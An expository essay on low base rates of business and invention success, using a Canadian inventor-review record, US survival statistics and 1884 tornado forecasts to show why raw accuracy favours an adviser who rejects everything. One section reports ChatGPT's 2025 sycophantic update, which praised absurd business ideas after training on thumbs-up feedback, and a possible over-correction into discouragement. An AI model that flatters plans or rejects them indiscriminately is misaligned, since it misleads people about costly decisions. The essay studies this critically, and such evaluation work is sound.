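# Low base rates of venture success and the always-skeptical adviser as a baseline

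## What the always-skeptical adviser is, and one case with known outcomes

An always-skeptical adviser rejects every plan, whatever its merits. A plan here means a business, invention or personal project that someone seeks advice on before its outcome is known. Researchers can use this imaginary adviser as a baseline for judging real advisers, human or machine. Most new businesses and ambitious projects miss their goals, so the baseline is hard to beat on a simple count of right and wrong answers. Its opposite, the always-encouraging adviser, approves every plan.

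Comparing a real adviser with these two requires a record of both the advice and the outcomes. Such records are scarce for new products, but a Canadian program for inventors produced a good one.

### The Canadian program

The Inventor's Assistance Program opened in 1976 at the Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario, and had evaluated more than 13,000 projects by 2000. Inventors paid a fee (about US$185 in 1995) that covered roughly half the program's costs, and the Canadian government paid the rest. The average client had already spent 6,625 Canadian dollars on the idea. In *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, Åstebro and Koehler (2007) compared the program's ratings with what later happened to the ideas.

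An analyst, typically an engineer, worked from the inventor's questionnaire and any supporting material, such as sketches, test reports and patent applications. The analyst also searched databases and looked up a few similar ideas in a library of past reviews. Analysts avoided personal contact with the inventor because they saw an impartial outsider's view as the main thing they offered.

They then marked the idea on 37 cues, including technical feasibility, tooling cost, existing competition and expected profitability. Each cue got an A (very good), a B (moderate) or a C (a critical flaw). An idea with a critical flaw on any cue normally got one of the two lowest overall ratings. Otherwise, the analyst weighed the marks by judgment, not by a formula. Colleagues heard a summary and agreed on the final rating, from A to E. Each evaluation took five to seven hours, and the client was free to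 ignore the result.

The outcomes came from a telephone survey of a random sample of past clients, 75% of whom responded. Interviewers asked whether the inventor had ever started to sell the invention or a later, improved version, and checked each yes with follow-up questions about revenue. Any sales revenue counted as success. The program had changed its criteria and scales in July 1989, so Åstebro and Koehler used only the 559 ideas from then until 1993.

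| Rating | Advice | Ideas | Share that reached the market | Median return among those that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Develop it | 28 | 71% | +26% (A and B combined) |
| B | May go forward, but collect more data | 38 | 24% | +26% (A and B combined) |
| C | Go forward; returns likely modest | 82 | 20% | −13.2% |
| D | Doubtful; do not develop further | 341 | 4% | −28.5% |
| E | Stop | 70 | 1% | not applicable |

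The ratings ranked the ideas correctly, both for reaching the market and for making money there, but the analysts were too optimistic about the ideas' chances. The bar for success was low, since a typical C idea that reached the market lost money, as the last column shows, and still counts as a success in this record.

The returns come from an earlier study of the program's clients, *The Return to Independent Invention* (Åstebro, 2003), and are based on few cases. Only 75 of the 1,091 inventions in that sample reached the market. Of those, 60% had negative returns, and six returned more than 1,400%.

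### Four counts and the rates they yield

An endorsement is advice to go ahead, and a rejection is advice to stop. Of the five ratings, Åstebro and Koehler counted A, B and C as endorsements and D and E as rejections. This gives a table with four cells.

| | Reached the market | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed (A, B, C) | 45 | 103 | 148 |
| Rejected (D, E) | 15 | 396 | 411 |
| Total | 60 | 499 | 559 |

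The bottom row shows the base rate, the share of plans in a given group that succeed, by a given definition, within a given time. Here the group is paying clients of one program, and success means any revenue by the time of the telephone call. The base rate is 60 in 559, or 10.7%. When one outcome is this much more common than the other, statisticians call this class imbalance.

The analysts could go wrong in two ways. They endorsed 103 ideas that failed (false encouragement), and they rejected 15 that succeeded (missed successes). Three rates describe how they did:

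- Sensitivity is the share of successful plans that the adviser endorsed: 45 of 60, or 75%.
- The false-encouragement rate is the share of failed plans that the adviser endorsed: 103 of 499, or 20.6%.
- Precision is the share of endorsed plans that succeeded: 45 of 148, or 30.4%.

The false-encouragement rate is the share of bad ideas that the analysts endorsed, which was about a fifth. It is easy to confuse with the share of endorsements that went wrong, because both fractions have the same 103 ideas as their numerator. Åstebro and Koehler report the second share, 69.6%, under the label "false positives". It is 103 of the 148 endorsed ideas, or one minus precision, and an inventor holding a favourable report would want to know it.

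Overall, the analysts were right on 441 of the 559 ideas, or 78.9%. Rejecting every idea would have been right on 499, or 89.3%. Åstebro and Koehler calculate that even endorsing 60 ideas at random would have been right more often than the analysts, at 80.7%.

They do not conclude that the program should have rejected everyone. Such advice, they write, "completely defeats the purpose" of a service that exists to find and encourage promising ideas. Comparing the two fixed advisers with the analysts shows why.

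| Adviser | Right overall | Sensitivity | False-encouragement rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program analysts | 78.9% | 75% | 20.6% | 30.4% |
| Always-skeptical | 89.3% | 0% | 0% | undefined (no endorsements) |
| Always-encouraging | 10.7% | 100% | 100% | 10.7% |

Before the review, an inventor in this group had about an 11% chance of ever selling anything. After an endorsement from the analysts the chance was 30%, and after a rejection it was under 4%. Either fixed adviser would have left it at 11%, because each gives everyone the same verdict. The always-skeptical adviser's 89.3% accuracy comes entirely from the share of submitted ideas that failed.

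The analysts did worse than the baseline partly because of which grades counted as an endorsement. If only an A had counted, they would have been right on 91.4% of the ideas, slightly better than the baseline, because A was the only grade at which more than half the ideas succeeded. But they would have failed to endorse 40 of the 60 ideas that succeeded. The advantage also looks fragile, because in a second survey, of clients from 1994 to 2001, only two ideas earned an A and neither reached the market.

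The second survey yielded 465 ideas, of which 40 succeeded. By then the analysts had drifted toward the "doubtful" rating and gave a D to 383 of the ideas. With the line back between C and D, they were right 81.1% of the time, slightly more often than before, and Åstebro and Koehler take this as a sign that the experts' forecasts stayed accurate. But the published percentages imply that the analysts endorsed only 14 of the 40 successes, so sensitivity had fallen from 75% to 35%. Precision had also fallen, from 30% to 18%. As the analysts moved closer to the always-skeptical adviser, they were right slightly more often but became worse at picking out the ideas worth pursuing.

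This record can show how rejected ideas fared on the market only because many inventors ignored the analysts' advice. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, found that 29% of inventors kept spending money after being advised to stop, and 51% kept spending time. The advice may still have affected some outcomes, so the four counts are a slightly imperfect measure of the analysts' foresight.

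### The same question, put to a chatbot

Far more people now ask a language model whether their idea is any good than ever asked Waterloo. OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) estimates that at least four million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start, run or grow a business, and that 29% of them had not started yet. *Main Street Entrepreneurship, Powered by ChatGPT* (Wadman, 2026), the report behind the estimate, puts "business ideation & validation" at only 6% of these prospective founders' use, compared with 15% each for marketing and branding.

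People also ask chatbots about personal decisions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a random sample of a million conversations with its chatbot Claude. Roughly 6% were requests for guidance on what to do next, and about a quarter of those concerned work and careers. One of Anthropic's examples of a bad answer is telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". The share of conversations seeking advice may be higher for ChatGPT. Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) puts requests for life advice at about 15% of conversations, based on an internal OpenAI document that an employee passed to The New York Times.

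Over-endorsement became a public issue after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. By the following Monday the company was withdrawing it. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) recounts one of the examples users had been posting, in which a user proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it.

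OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives a fuller account. During reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the company scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that score well. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and admitted that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier.

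Users click thumbs-up within seconds of reading advice about a plan, so the click can show whether they liked the answer but not whether the plan worked. The inventions in the Canadian record took about a year and a half on average to reach the market, and researchers needed a telephone survey to find out which ones had.

Hardly anyone would dispute that the praise for the gag gift was excessive. Most plans are less obliging, and an evaluator who says that a model endorses too much has to say what it is too much against. Researchers have used several reference points:

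- Other people's answers. Mediafax's *Și-a căutat iubirea cu ajutorul inteligenței artificiale* cites a Stanford study, published in Science in March 2026, in which 11 models sided with users in personal conflicts 49% more often than humans did.
- The merit of the work. Anthropic's automatic grader checks, among other things, whether praise is proportional to the merit of the idea. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) adds the ability one would expect of that user.
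- The amount of criticism. A taxonomy in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) includes praise of a user's plans or decisions "without sufficient critique".

Comparison with a human baseline can show that models are more agreeable than people, but people may be too harsh or too kind. The standards of merit and sufficient critique can be applied only if someone knows how good the plan is. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) points out that personal questions often have no right answer, so a single reply is hard to judge. Records of outcomes help, at least for many plans taken together.

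Endorsing many more plans than succeed does not by itself make a model sycophantic. The Canadian analysts endorsed 26% of the ideas in a group where 11% succeeded, yet their endorsement nearly tripled an inventor's chances. They would fail a test that used the base rate as its standard, while the always-skeptical adviser would pass.

Testing a chatbot on silly ideas has the same weakness. After OpenAI withdrew the update, Tangermann collected a few such trials for the magazine Futurism in *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You're Quitting Your Job*. ChatGPT urged one user not to resign over a scheme to match stray lids with jars. It warned the magazine's testers against a plan for people to mail in their spare coins, but then cheered them for quitting work to peel other people's oranges. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, thought the company might have "over-corrected". These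 trials can't show whether it did, because every idea in them is terrible and an adviser who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Detecting an over-correction requires some plans that went on to succeed, and the Canadian sample had 60 of them.

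## How the base rate depends on what counts as success

The 11% base rate in the Canadian record applies to one group and one definition of success. With another group or definition, the always-skeptical adviser would have given the same advice but been right more or less often. The claim that most ventures fail therefore can't be judged true or false until someone specifies which ventures, what counts as failure and by when.

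### The survival curve

The base rate changes a lot depending only on when survival is measured. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, a US government agency, checks each March which of the workplaces that opened in earlier years are still running. *22.1% of New US Businesses Close Within a Year*, an analysis by the loan marketplace LendingTree, uses the bureau's figures through March 2025. The last column of the table below counts each closure as a correct call for the always-skeptical adviser.

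| Years after opening | Opened in 2013, still open | Newest figures, still open | Always-skeptical adviser right (newest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| 5 | 50.6% | 51.4% | 48.6% |
| 10 | 34.7% | 34.7% | 65.3% |

The newest figures come from three different sets of businesses, which opened in the years ending March 2024, March 2020 and March 2015, but they are within two percentage points of the figures for the single 2013 cohort.

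The always-skeptical adviser is wrong about nearly four in five businesses if success means surviving one year, and about half if it means surviving five. Whether most businesses survive five years depends on which years are measured. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) puts average five-year survival from 1994 to 2022 at 49.2%, so most new businesses closed within five years on average over that period, although this was not true of the newest cohort.

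After that, the adviser's record keeps improving because businesses keep closing. Of the establishments that opened in March 1994, 18.0% were still in business 23 years later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018). Rim (2025), in *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years*, puts survival after three decades at around 13%, so an adviser who always predicted failure would be right about 87% of the time over that period.

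The risk of closing is highest at the start. The SBA Office of Advocacy finds that 69.5% of businesses that reach five years also reach ten. An owner who asks in year five whether to carry on belongs to a much safer group than someone who has yet to open, so an adviser who quotes the newcomer's odds to that owner overstates the risk.

### Who counts as having started

The bureau counts establishments, meaning single business locations, so it records a chain's new branch as a birth. This makes little difference to early survival rates. *National Report on Early-Stage Entrepreneurship in the United States* (Fairlie, 2026) notes that these rates have historically been very similar for establishments and whole firms.

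The rule for when a business's life begins matters more. An establishment's birth date is the quarter in which it first reports employees, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Frequently Asked Questions*, and by definition it cannot count as closed while it is less than a year old. As a result, the data include only businesses that survived to their first March, as the Utah Department of Workforce Services' *Establishment Turnover in Utah* (2025) explains. A café that opens in May and closes by Christmas is not in the figures. "One year" is also imprecise, since a business that opened in April 2023 was almost two years old when the bureau checked for it in March 2025.

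Businesses without employees make up 82.3% of American small businesses. *The Promise and Peril of Entrepreneurship* (Fairlie, Kroff and colleagues, 2022) linked tax and payroll records to follow every US startup, with or without employees. It found about 4.1 million startups a year, 89% of which began with no employees. Only 59% survived one year, 47% two years and 33% five years.

A business that starts without employees and hires someone three years later is counted as new in the payroll-based figures, even though it has already survived its riskiest years. Of the startups that had employees in their seventh year, 19% had begun with none.

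The broad count includes consultants, contractors and people with a hobby that earns a little money, many of whom never meant to build anything lasting. So Fairlie and colleagues also tried a narrower definition, which leaves out sole proprietors who have no employer identification number (a tax number for businesses). Five-year survival rose to 45%, which they treat as an upper bound. For someone planning to sell candles from home, the 33% figure is probably the closer guide, and the always-skeptical adviser would be right about two such people in three.

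Some attempts are even shorter. Fairlie counts new entrepreneurs using a monthly household survey, and includes anyone who has begun to work at least 15 hours a week in their own business. In 2025, an average of 0.36% of adults did so each month. The yearly rate would be only six to eight times as high, rather than twelve, because the same person can start and stop more than once in a year. Many people change careers this way, and an annual check on surviving businesses can miss these short attempts.

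All these counts leave out people who asked for advice and then never opened a business, while the Canadian record includes them as failures. This difference probably explains a good part of the gap between the 11% success rate in Waterloo and the 50% rate in the American payroll data.

### Closing is not the same as failing

LendingTree calls every closure a failure, although it acknowledges that a company that closes one location may still be running others. Owners also close businesses because they retire, finish a contract or get a better offer.

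In 1996 the US Census Bureau surveyed people who had owned a business in 1992. It asked those whose business had since closed whether the business was successful or unsuccessful when they decided to stop. The responses included 3,009 closed businesses that had started between 1989 and 1992, and 29.1% of their owners chose "successful". Owners decided for themselves what the word meant, so it can cover personal aims as well as profit.

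Firms that began with no capital were among the most likely to close, yet 41% of the owners who closed one called it a success, compared with under 14% of owners who closed a retail firm. *Analysis of Young Small Firms That Have Closed*, a Census Bureau working paper on small businesses from the same years, found that owners who closed successfully were moving on to more attractive alternatives.

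The reliability of the 29% depends on which owners answered the survey. Only around 60% did, and closed businesses are hard to find. A check against the Census Bureau's register of employers found that 75% of the new employers who had answered were still open after four years, compared with 45% of those who had not. If the 60% response rate held for this group, then out of every 100 employers surveyed, about 15 had closed and answered while 22 had closed and not answered, so most closures are missing from the answers.

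The 29% figure assumes that owners who closed successful businesses were as likely to respond as owners who closed unsuccessful ones. It would be too high if owners who went bankrupt were less willing to fill in a government form about it, and too low if owners who sold up and moved abroad were harder to reach.

Taken at face value, the figure lowers the always-skeptical adviser's score considerably. In the same register, 49.6% of new employers were still open after four years. With the closures that owners would call successful included, about 64% of new businesses had either survived or ended well. An adviser who had predicted a bad end for all of them would have been right in about 36% of cases.

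But counting happy closures as successes while still counting every open business as one would overstate how often founders succeed. The Canadian inventions that reached the market and lost money suggest that many open businesses are disappointments, and survival figures do not show what the owner earned.

### The claim that 90% of restaurants fail in their first year

In summer 2003, an American Express advertisement shown with an NBC reality series about a restaurant claimed that 90% of restaurants fail during their first year. *Why Restaurants Fail* (2005), by Parsa, Self and colleagues, reports that they asked American Express for its data and the company replied in writing that it could not provide any. The advertisement may only have repeated folklore, since researchers were already calling a similar claim about all new businesses a myth in 1989.

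The claim that 90% of new restaurants fail in their first year is hard to believe because the industry was growing by 3 to 4% a year. Parsa and colleagues simulated a market of 1,500 restaurants with ordinary rates of opening and turnover. After twenty years, the market had shrunk to 254 restaurants if 90% of newcomers failed in their first year, but had grown to 3,287 if 30% did. The second result is much closer to the industry's actual growth.

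"Why Restaurants Fail" (2005) used health department permits to follow 2,439 restaurants in Columbus, Ohio, from 1996 to 1999. About 26% failed in the first year and about 60% within three years. These figures overstate failure because any change of legal ownership required a new permit, so a restaurant was counted as a failure even if its owner had retired or taken on a partner.

Luo and Stark (2014), in *Only the Bad Die Young*, used payroll records of 81,000 independent full-service restaurants in eight western states from 1992 to 2011. They counted a restaurant as failed when it stopped employing people. If it was sold, they stopped tracking it at the date of sale and did not count it as a failure. By this definition, 17% of the restaurants failed in their first year, compared with 19% of other service businesses.

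The two studies cover different places and kinds of restaurant, so the definition explains only part of the gap between 26% and 17%. Both results are far below 90%, and so is the rate in the newest national figures. LendingTree finds that 14.7% of new businesses in accommodation and food services closed within a year, the second-lowest rate of the 19 industries it lists.

An inflated failure rate makes skeptics seem more accurate than they are. By Luo and Stark's count, an adviser who told every would-be restaurateur not to open would have been proved right within a year about one time in six. If the advertisement had been correct, it would have been nine times in ten.

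### Projects and personal goals

Personal plans rarely leave records as good as payroll records. Crowdfunding is an exception, because a website logs both the attempt and the result. Kickstarter, where people ask the public to fund creative projects, listed 624,712 launched projects on its *Stats* page in April 2024. Of those no longer raising money, 41.4% had been successfully funded. The rate was still about 41% in January 2026, when EBSCO, a reference publisher, put the number of funded projects at 292,730.

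An always-skeptical adviser would have been right about 59% of these campaigns, but that rate varies widely by category. Kickstarter's *The Creative Download* (2025) reports an 80% success rate for tabletop games in 2024, so the same adviser would have been right about only 20% of those campaigns.

The 80% success rate covers only launched campaigns, not drafts that people abandoned before launch. A campaign counts as a success if the public pledged enough money. The rate does not measure whether the game was good, arrived, or earned its designer a living, all of which would matter to someone thinking of leaving a job to design games.

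Other personal goals are harder to count. University records show who enrolled and who graduated, but they count a student who leaves after two years for a good job as a dropout. New Year's resolutions are self-reported, and the person who made one also decides whether they kept it. Anyone who quotes a success rate for resolutions has to say whether it covers everyone who made one on 1 January or only those still trying in February.

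### One founder, several base rates

Suppose a woman in Seattle is about to open a full-service restaurant with four employees, and she wants to know the chance that it will still be open in five years. Her restaurant belongs to several groups, and LendingTree gives figures for three of them.

| Group | Still open after five years | Always-skeptical adviser right |
|---|---|---|
| New US businesses with employees | 51.4% | 48.6% |
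| Those in Washington state | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Those in accommodation and food services | 59.3% | 40.7% |

The founder's business will probably close if judged by the survival rate in her state, but will probably survive if judged by the rate in her industry. Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem. One case belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and the frequencies alone do not determine which group to use.

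The common rule of taking the narrowest group that still has enough cases is sensible, but it doesn't help her choose between these two, because neither group contains the other. The obvious narrower group is food businesses in Washington, but LendingTree has no figure for it. She can estimate one by assuming that location changes the odds of survival by the same factor in every industry. Washington's odds are about 0.69 times the national odds, and the food industry's are about 1.38 times. The national odds are 1.06 to 1, so hers are 1.06 × 0.69 × 1.38, or about 1.01 to 1, which is about a 50% chance. The assumption is convenient, but she can't check it with these figures.

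Luo and Stark studied a group that fits her better in some ways. Half of the restaurants in the western US that opened with five or fewer employees closed within 3.75 years, so based on their data, her chance of lasting five years is below 50%. But the data end in 2011 and combine Washington with seven other states.

Whether restaurants outlast other service businesses depends on how many employees they start with. Across all sizes, restaurants had a slightly longer median life (4.5 years against 4.25), but among businesses that started with five or fewer employees, restaurants had a slightly shorter one (3.75 years against 4.0).

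The base rate also depends on how much money a firm starts with. In the Census Bureau's 1996 survey, 15% of firms that started with $50,000 or more had closed, compared with 45% of those that started with nothing. Non-response makes both figures too low, but the gap between them is large. Some of that gap may exist because banks tend to finance businesses they expect to last.

The year of opening also matters, and she can't know in advance how good a year hers will be. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *1-year survival rates for new business establishments by year and location* (2024) gives rates from 71.4% for businesses that opened in the South Atlantic states in 2008 to 84.6% for those that opened in the Pacific states in 2021. Washington has both the lowest first-year closure rate of any state in LendingTree's ranking and the highest five-year rate, but the two figures describe businesses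 that opened four years apart.

If a founder keeps adding details to narrow the group of ventures she compares with hers, she ends up with only her own, which has no track record. At some point an adviser has to stop counting how many similar ventures succeeded and judge how her plan differs from theirs.

This problem matters less when comparing advisers on the same ideas. The Canadian analysts and the always-skeptical baseline were both judged on the same 559 ideas, so the base rate was the same for both, whatever the right group for any one inventor might have been. The comparison becomes misleading when an evaluator compares an adviser's endorsement rate with the failure rate of a different group. A chatbot that endorsed half of all plans to open a business with employees would seem far too optimistic compared with the Canadian figure, but about right compared with the five-year survival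 rate.

The table below gives the always-skeptical adviser's score under several definitions of success. The last row uses the strictest definition, a very large success, which about 1.9% of startups reach.

| Group and definition of success | Base rate | Always-skeptical adviser right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent full-service restaurant, western US: open after 1 year | 83% | 17% |
| New US business with employees: open after 1 year | 77.9% | 22.1% |
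| New US business with employees: open after 4 years, or closed and called successful by its owner | about 64% | about 36% |
| New US business with employees: open after 5 years | 51.4% | 48.6% |
| US startup, without sole proprietors who lack an employer number: open after 5 years | 45% | 55% |
| Kickstarter project: funded | 41.4% | 58.6% |
| New US business with employees: open after 10 years | 34.7% | 65.3% |
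| Any US startup, with or without employees: open after 5 years | 33% | 67% |
| US business with employees, opened in March 1994: open after 23 years | 18.0% | 82.0% |
| Invention reviewed in Waterloo: any sales revenue | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Startup: very large success | 1.9% | 98.1% |

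## Why raw accuracy favours an adviser who never endorses

A real adviser and the always-skeptical adviser disagree only about the plans that the real adviser endorses. Both reject the others, so they are right or wrong together on those. Any difference in their accuracy therefore comes from the endorsed plans, where the real adviser is right about each success and the always-skeptical adviser is right about each failure.

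Suppose an adviser judges N plans, with *a* correct endorsements, *b* false encouragements, *c* missed successes and *d* correct rejections. An always-skeptical adviser would be right about all *b* + *d* failures.

- Real adviser's accuracy: (a + d) / N
- Always-skeptical adviser's accuracy: (b + d) / N
- Difference: (a − b) / N

The real adviser beats the baseline only if *a* is larger than *b*, meaning that more than half of the endorsed plans succeed. The missed successes, *c*, don't affect the comparison, so an adviser who endorses one sure thing and rejects 558 other ideas beats the baseline, however many of the 558 were good.

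For the Canadian inventions the formula gives (45 − 103) / 559, or −10.4 percentage points, the gap between the analysts' 78.9% and the baseline's 89.3%. The A ideas (20 successes, 8 failures) raised the analysts' accuracy relative to the baseline by 2.1 points. The B ideas (9 and 29) lowered it by 3.6 points and the C ideas (16 and 66) by 8.9, even though B and C ideas reached the market about twice as often as the average submission.

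The rarer success is, the harder it is to get more than half of the endorsements right. An adviser does so only if the likelihood ratio (sensitivity divided by the false-encouragement rate) is greater than the number of failures per success. In Waterloo there were 8.3 failures per success, so the analysts' ratio of 3.6 was too low. If success means becoming one of the 1.9% of startups that do extremely well, the adviser needs a ratio of about 52. But if success means surviving five years, which 51.4% of new American employers do, even an adviser who endorses at random will beat the always-skeptical one.

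### Finley's tornado forecasts

Meteorologists faced this problem in 1884. John Park Finley was a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, which then produced the country's weather forecasts. From March to May, he used weather maps drawn at 7 a.m. and 3 p.m. to judge whether conditions favoured tornadoes in each of 18 districts covering the central and eastern United States. Most forecasts were for the next eight hours. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the combined results.

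| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley published his results that July as percentages of correct forecasts, and over the three months he was right 96.6% of the time. In August, a letter writer who signed as "G" objected in the journal *Science* that an "ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still be right 95% of the time (quoted in Beh, 2024, *Looking Into the i of the Storm*). Beh suspects that G was Grove Karl Gilbert, a geologist who published a longer reply in September.

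Gilbert praised the forecasts. *Finley's Tornado Predictions* (Halbert, 2021) reprints Gilbert's opening paragraphs, where he calls it a fallacy to treat forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult. Someone who predicted "no tornado" all 2,803 times would have been right 98.2% of the time without looking at a map. The formula gives the same gap, since (28 − 72) / 2,803 is −1.6 points.

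Gilbert added that the constant forecast would have beaten Finley's forecasts in every period Finley had published, but it loses in one of them by the counts Murphy reprints.

| Forecasts | "Tornado" forecasts | Of which correct | Finley right | Always "no tornado" right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8-hour | 43 | 6 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| April, 8-hour | 25 | 11 | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| May, 8-hour | 10 | 8 | 98.6% | 97.5% |
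| May, 16-hour | 22 | 3 | 95.2% | 98.1% |

The exception is the only set in which more than half of Finley's tornado forecasts came true, but ten forecasts are too few to show that he had improved.

Finley could have raised his accuracy by discarding information. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, imagines him tossing a coin after each tornado forecast and keeping the forecast only if the coin landed heads. This would have left him with about 51 tornado forecasts, 14 of them correct. Based on Stephenson's counts, Finley's accuracy would have risen from 96.6% to 97.4%, though he would have correctly forecast half as many tornadoes. The same method works for any adviser whose endorsements fail more often than they succeed. If the Waterloo analysts had withdrawn half of their endorsements at random, their expected accuracy would have risen from 79%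 to about 84%.

Finley's forecasts carried a good deal of information. A tornado occurred in 1.8% of all cases, but in 28% of those where he forecast one and in 0.9% of those where he did not. Stephenson calculates that someone issuing the same number of tornado forecasts at random would have got about two right, compared with Finley's 28. Finley had more than 800 reporting stations but thought them too few to cover the territory, so his 72 false alarms probably include some tornadoes that occurred but were never reported to him.

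Within six months of Finley's paper, three people had proposed better measures. Gilbert left out the correct "no tornado" forecasts, which gave Finley a score of 0.228 out of 1. When he also subtracted the hits a guesser would get by luck, the score fell to 0.216. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce imagined that an infallible witness had answered some of the questions and an ignorant one had guessed the rest. He calculated that the infallible witness's share would have to be 0.523 to produce Finley's results. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a measure that gave 0.142.

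A forecaster who always says "no tornado" scores zero on Gilbert's measures and on Peirce's, which corrects the main flaw of raw accuracy. But the same 2,803 forecasts score anywhere from 0.14 to 0.52 depending on the measure, so an evaluator's choice of measure matters a great deal. In 1893 the meteorologist Köppen doubted that any single number could adequately evaluate forecasts, and preferred to tabulate the weather that had followed each kind of forecast. Murphy found that later researchers reinvented and renamed several of the 1880s measures, apparently without having read the originals.

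### From "more accurate" to "better"

The accuracy result can make the case for the skeptic look stronger than it is. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The always-skeptical adviser is right about more plans than the real adviser.
2. A false encouragement and a missed success cost the same.
3. The better adviser is the one whose mistakes cost less in total.
4. Therefore the always-skeptical adviser is the better adviser.

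For the inventions and the tornadoes, the claim about accuracy is simple arithmetic. The conclusion also depends on the claim that both kinds of error are equally bad, which is easy to leave unstated.

Suppose instead that one missed success does as much harm as *k* false encouragements. The always-skeptical adviser would have missed all 60 successful inventions, for a total harm of 60*k*. The analysts missed 15 and wrongly encouraged 103 inventors, for a total of 15*k* + 103. The analysts do less harm if *k* is above 103/45, or about 2.3. For Finley the threshold is 72/28, so his forecasts were better than always predicting no tornado if a missed tornado does more than about 2.6 times the harm of a false alarm.

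Stephenson says that missing a tornado is generally more damaging than a false alarm. Nichols, whom Murphy also discusses, argued in 1890 that the more a correct warning saves relative to the harm of a false one, the lower the probability needed to justify issuing it. A 28% chance might be plenty for a tornado warning but far too low for an ordinary forecast of rain.

For inventions, it is less clear which kind of error costs more. Fourteen of the analysts' 15 missed successes had a D rating, and the typical D idea that reached the market lost 28.5% of the money put into it. In those cases the advice to stop, which counts as an error in the record, would usually have saved the inventor money. But a few inventions in the earlier study of the program's clients returned more than 1,400%, and missing one of those could outweigh a lot of wasted spending. The four counts don't show whether the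 analysts tended to catch the big winners. Still, it would be a strange coincidence in either field if the two kinds of error cost the same, and an evaluator who ranks advisers by accuracy assumes that they do.

### Heuristics that almost always work

Scott Alexander's essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes experts who have become always-skeptical advisers. One of them guards a shop that almost nobody would want to rob. Every noise he investigates turns out to be the wind, so he stops investigating and does the crossword. He is right 99.9% of the time, and Alexander argues that the owner could replace him with a rock that has "there are no robbers" written on it. Alexander makes the same argument about a doctor who sends every patient home with aspirin and a futurist who predicts that no invention will ever matter.

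Alexander suggests that experts may end up like this because they are lazy, or because they fear the humiliation of getting something wrong that a rock would have got right. He also describes a selection effect, using the example of a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. The island's queen punishes advisers who raise false alarms and promotes those who never do. When the volcano erupts after 500 years, everyone left at court has been saying it is safe.

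The queen's mistake is easy to make because the evidence supports it for a long time. At those odds, there is a 61% chance that 500 years will pass without an eruption, and during that time an honest expert's alarms would all be false. Successful plans are much more common than eruptions, so an employer could catch an always-skeptical business adviser sooner, but only by checking what happened to the rejected plans.

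Alexander also worries about false confidence. Someone who is 99.9% sure that nothing will happen asks several experts, hears the same from all of them, and becomes 99.999% sure, a hundredfold increase in the odds. If the experts were all repeating the rule of thumb, the person should have stayed at 99.9%.

The Canadian figures show how much this error can affect a plan. One rejection from the analysts lowered an idea's chance of reaching the market from 10.7% to 3.6%. If three panels as accurate as the analysts rejected the idea, and their errors were independent, the chance would fall below 0.4%. Rejections from three always-skeptical advisers would leave it at 10.7%. The inventor can't tell these two cases apart without knowing how often the advisers say yes.

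In *Rock is Strong*, a reply to Alexander, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a constant answer is often more useful than Alexander allows, partly because people hire experts for reasons other than information. A visible guard deters thieves, and the insurance company may insist on one. Mowshowitz even defends the doctor. He supposes that she sees 160,000 patients over a career and misses three cancers, one of which was untreatable. That is one preventable death per 80,000 patients, and she spares many others false alarms and pointless treatment. He made these numbers up, so they show only that the doctor could be doing more good than harm.

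He also thinks the rule helps people who don't follow it blindly. A guard who remembers that a noise is nearly always the wind will waste less time, provided he still gets up when he hears breaking glass. An adviser can likewise start from the base rate before reading a business plan.

Mowshowitz doubts that Alexander's futurist would have the best record. The futurist looks good only while nobody asks for probabilities. If he gives every surprising event a chance of nearly zero, his score should collapse the first time one happens. How far it falls depends on the scoring rule. A logarithmic score penalises a forecaster infinitely if an event he called impossible happens. Under the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the penalty is much smaller, and smaller than Mowshowitz implies. Someone who gave every Waterloo idea a 0% chance would score 0.107, against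 0.096 for someone who gave each idea the base rate (lower is better).

He mostly blames the listener for false confidence, since the listener ought to notice that the experts know the rule too. He adds that the experts' agreement can still have some value when the rule is right 90% of the time instead of 99.9%, because they have at least confirmed that the case belongs to the group the rule describes. That seems right for an expert who would have spoken up about an unusual case, but an adviser who rejects everything would not have, so the argument gives no weight to that adviser's verdict.

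### When a constant "no" is the right policy

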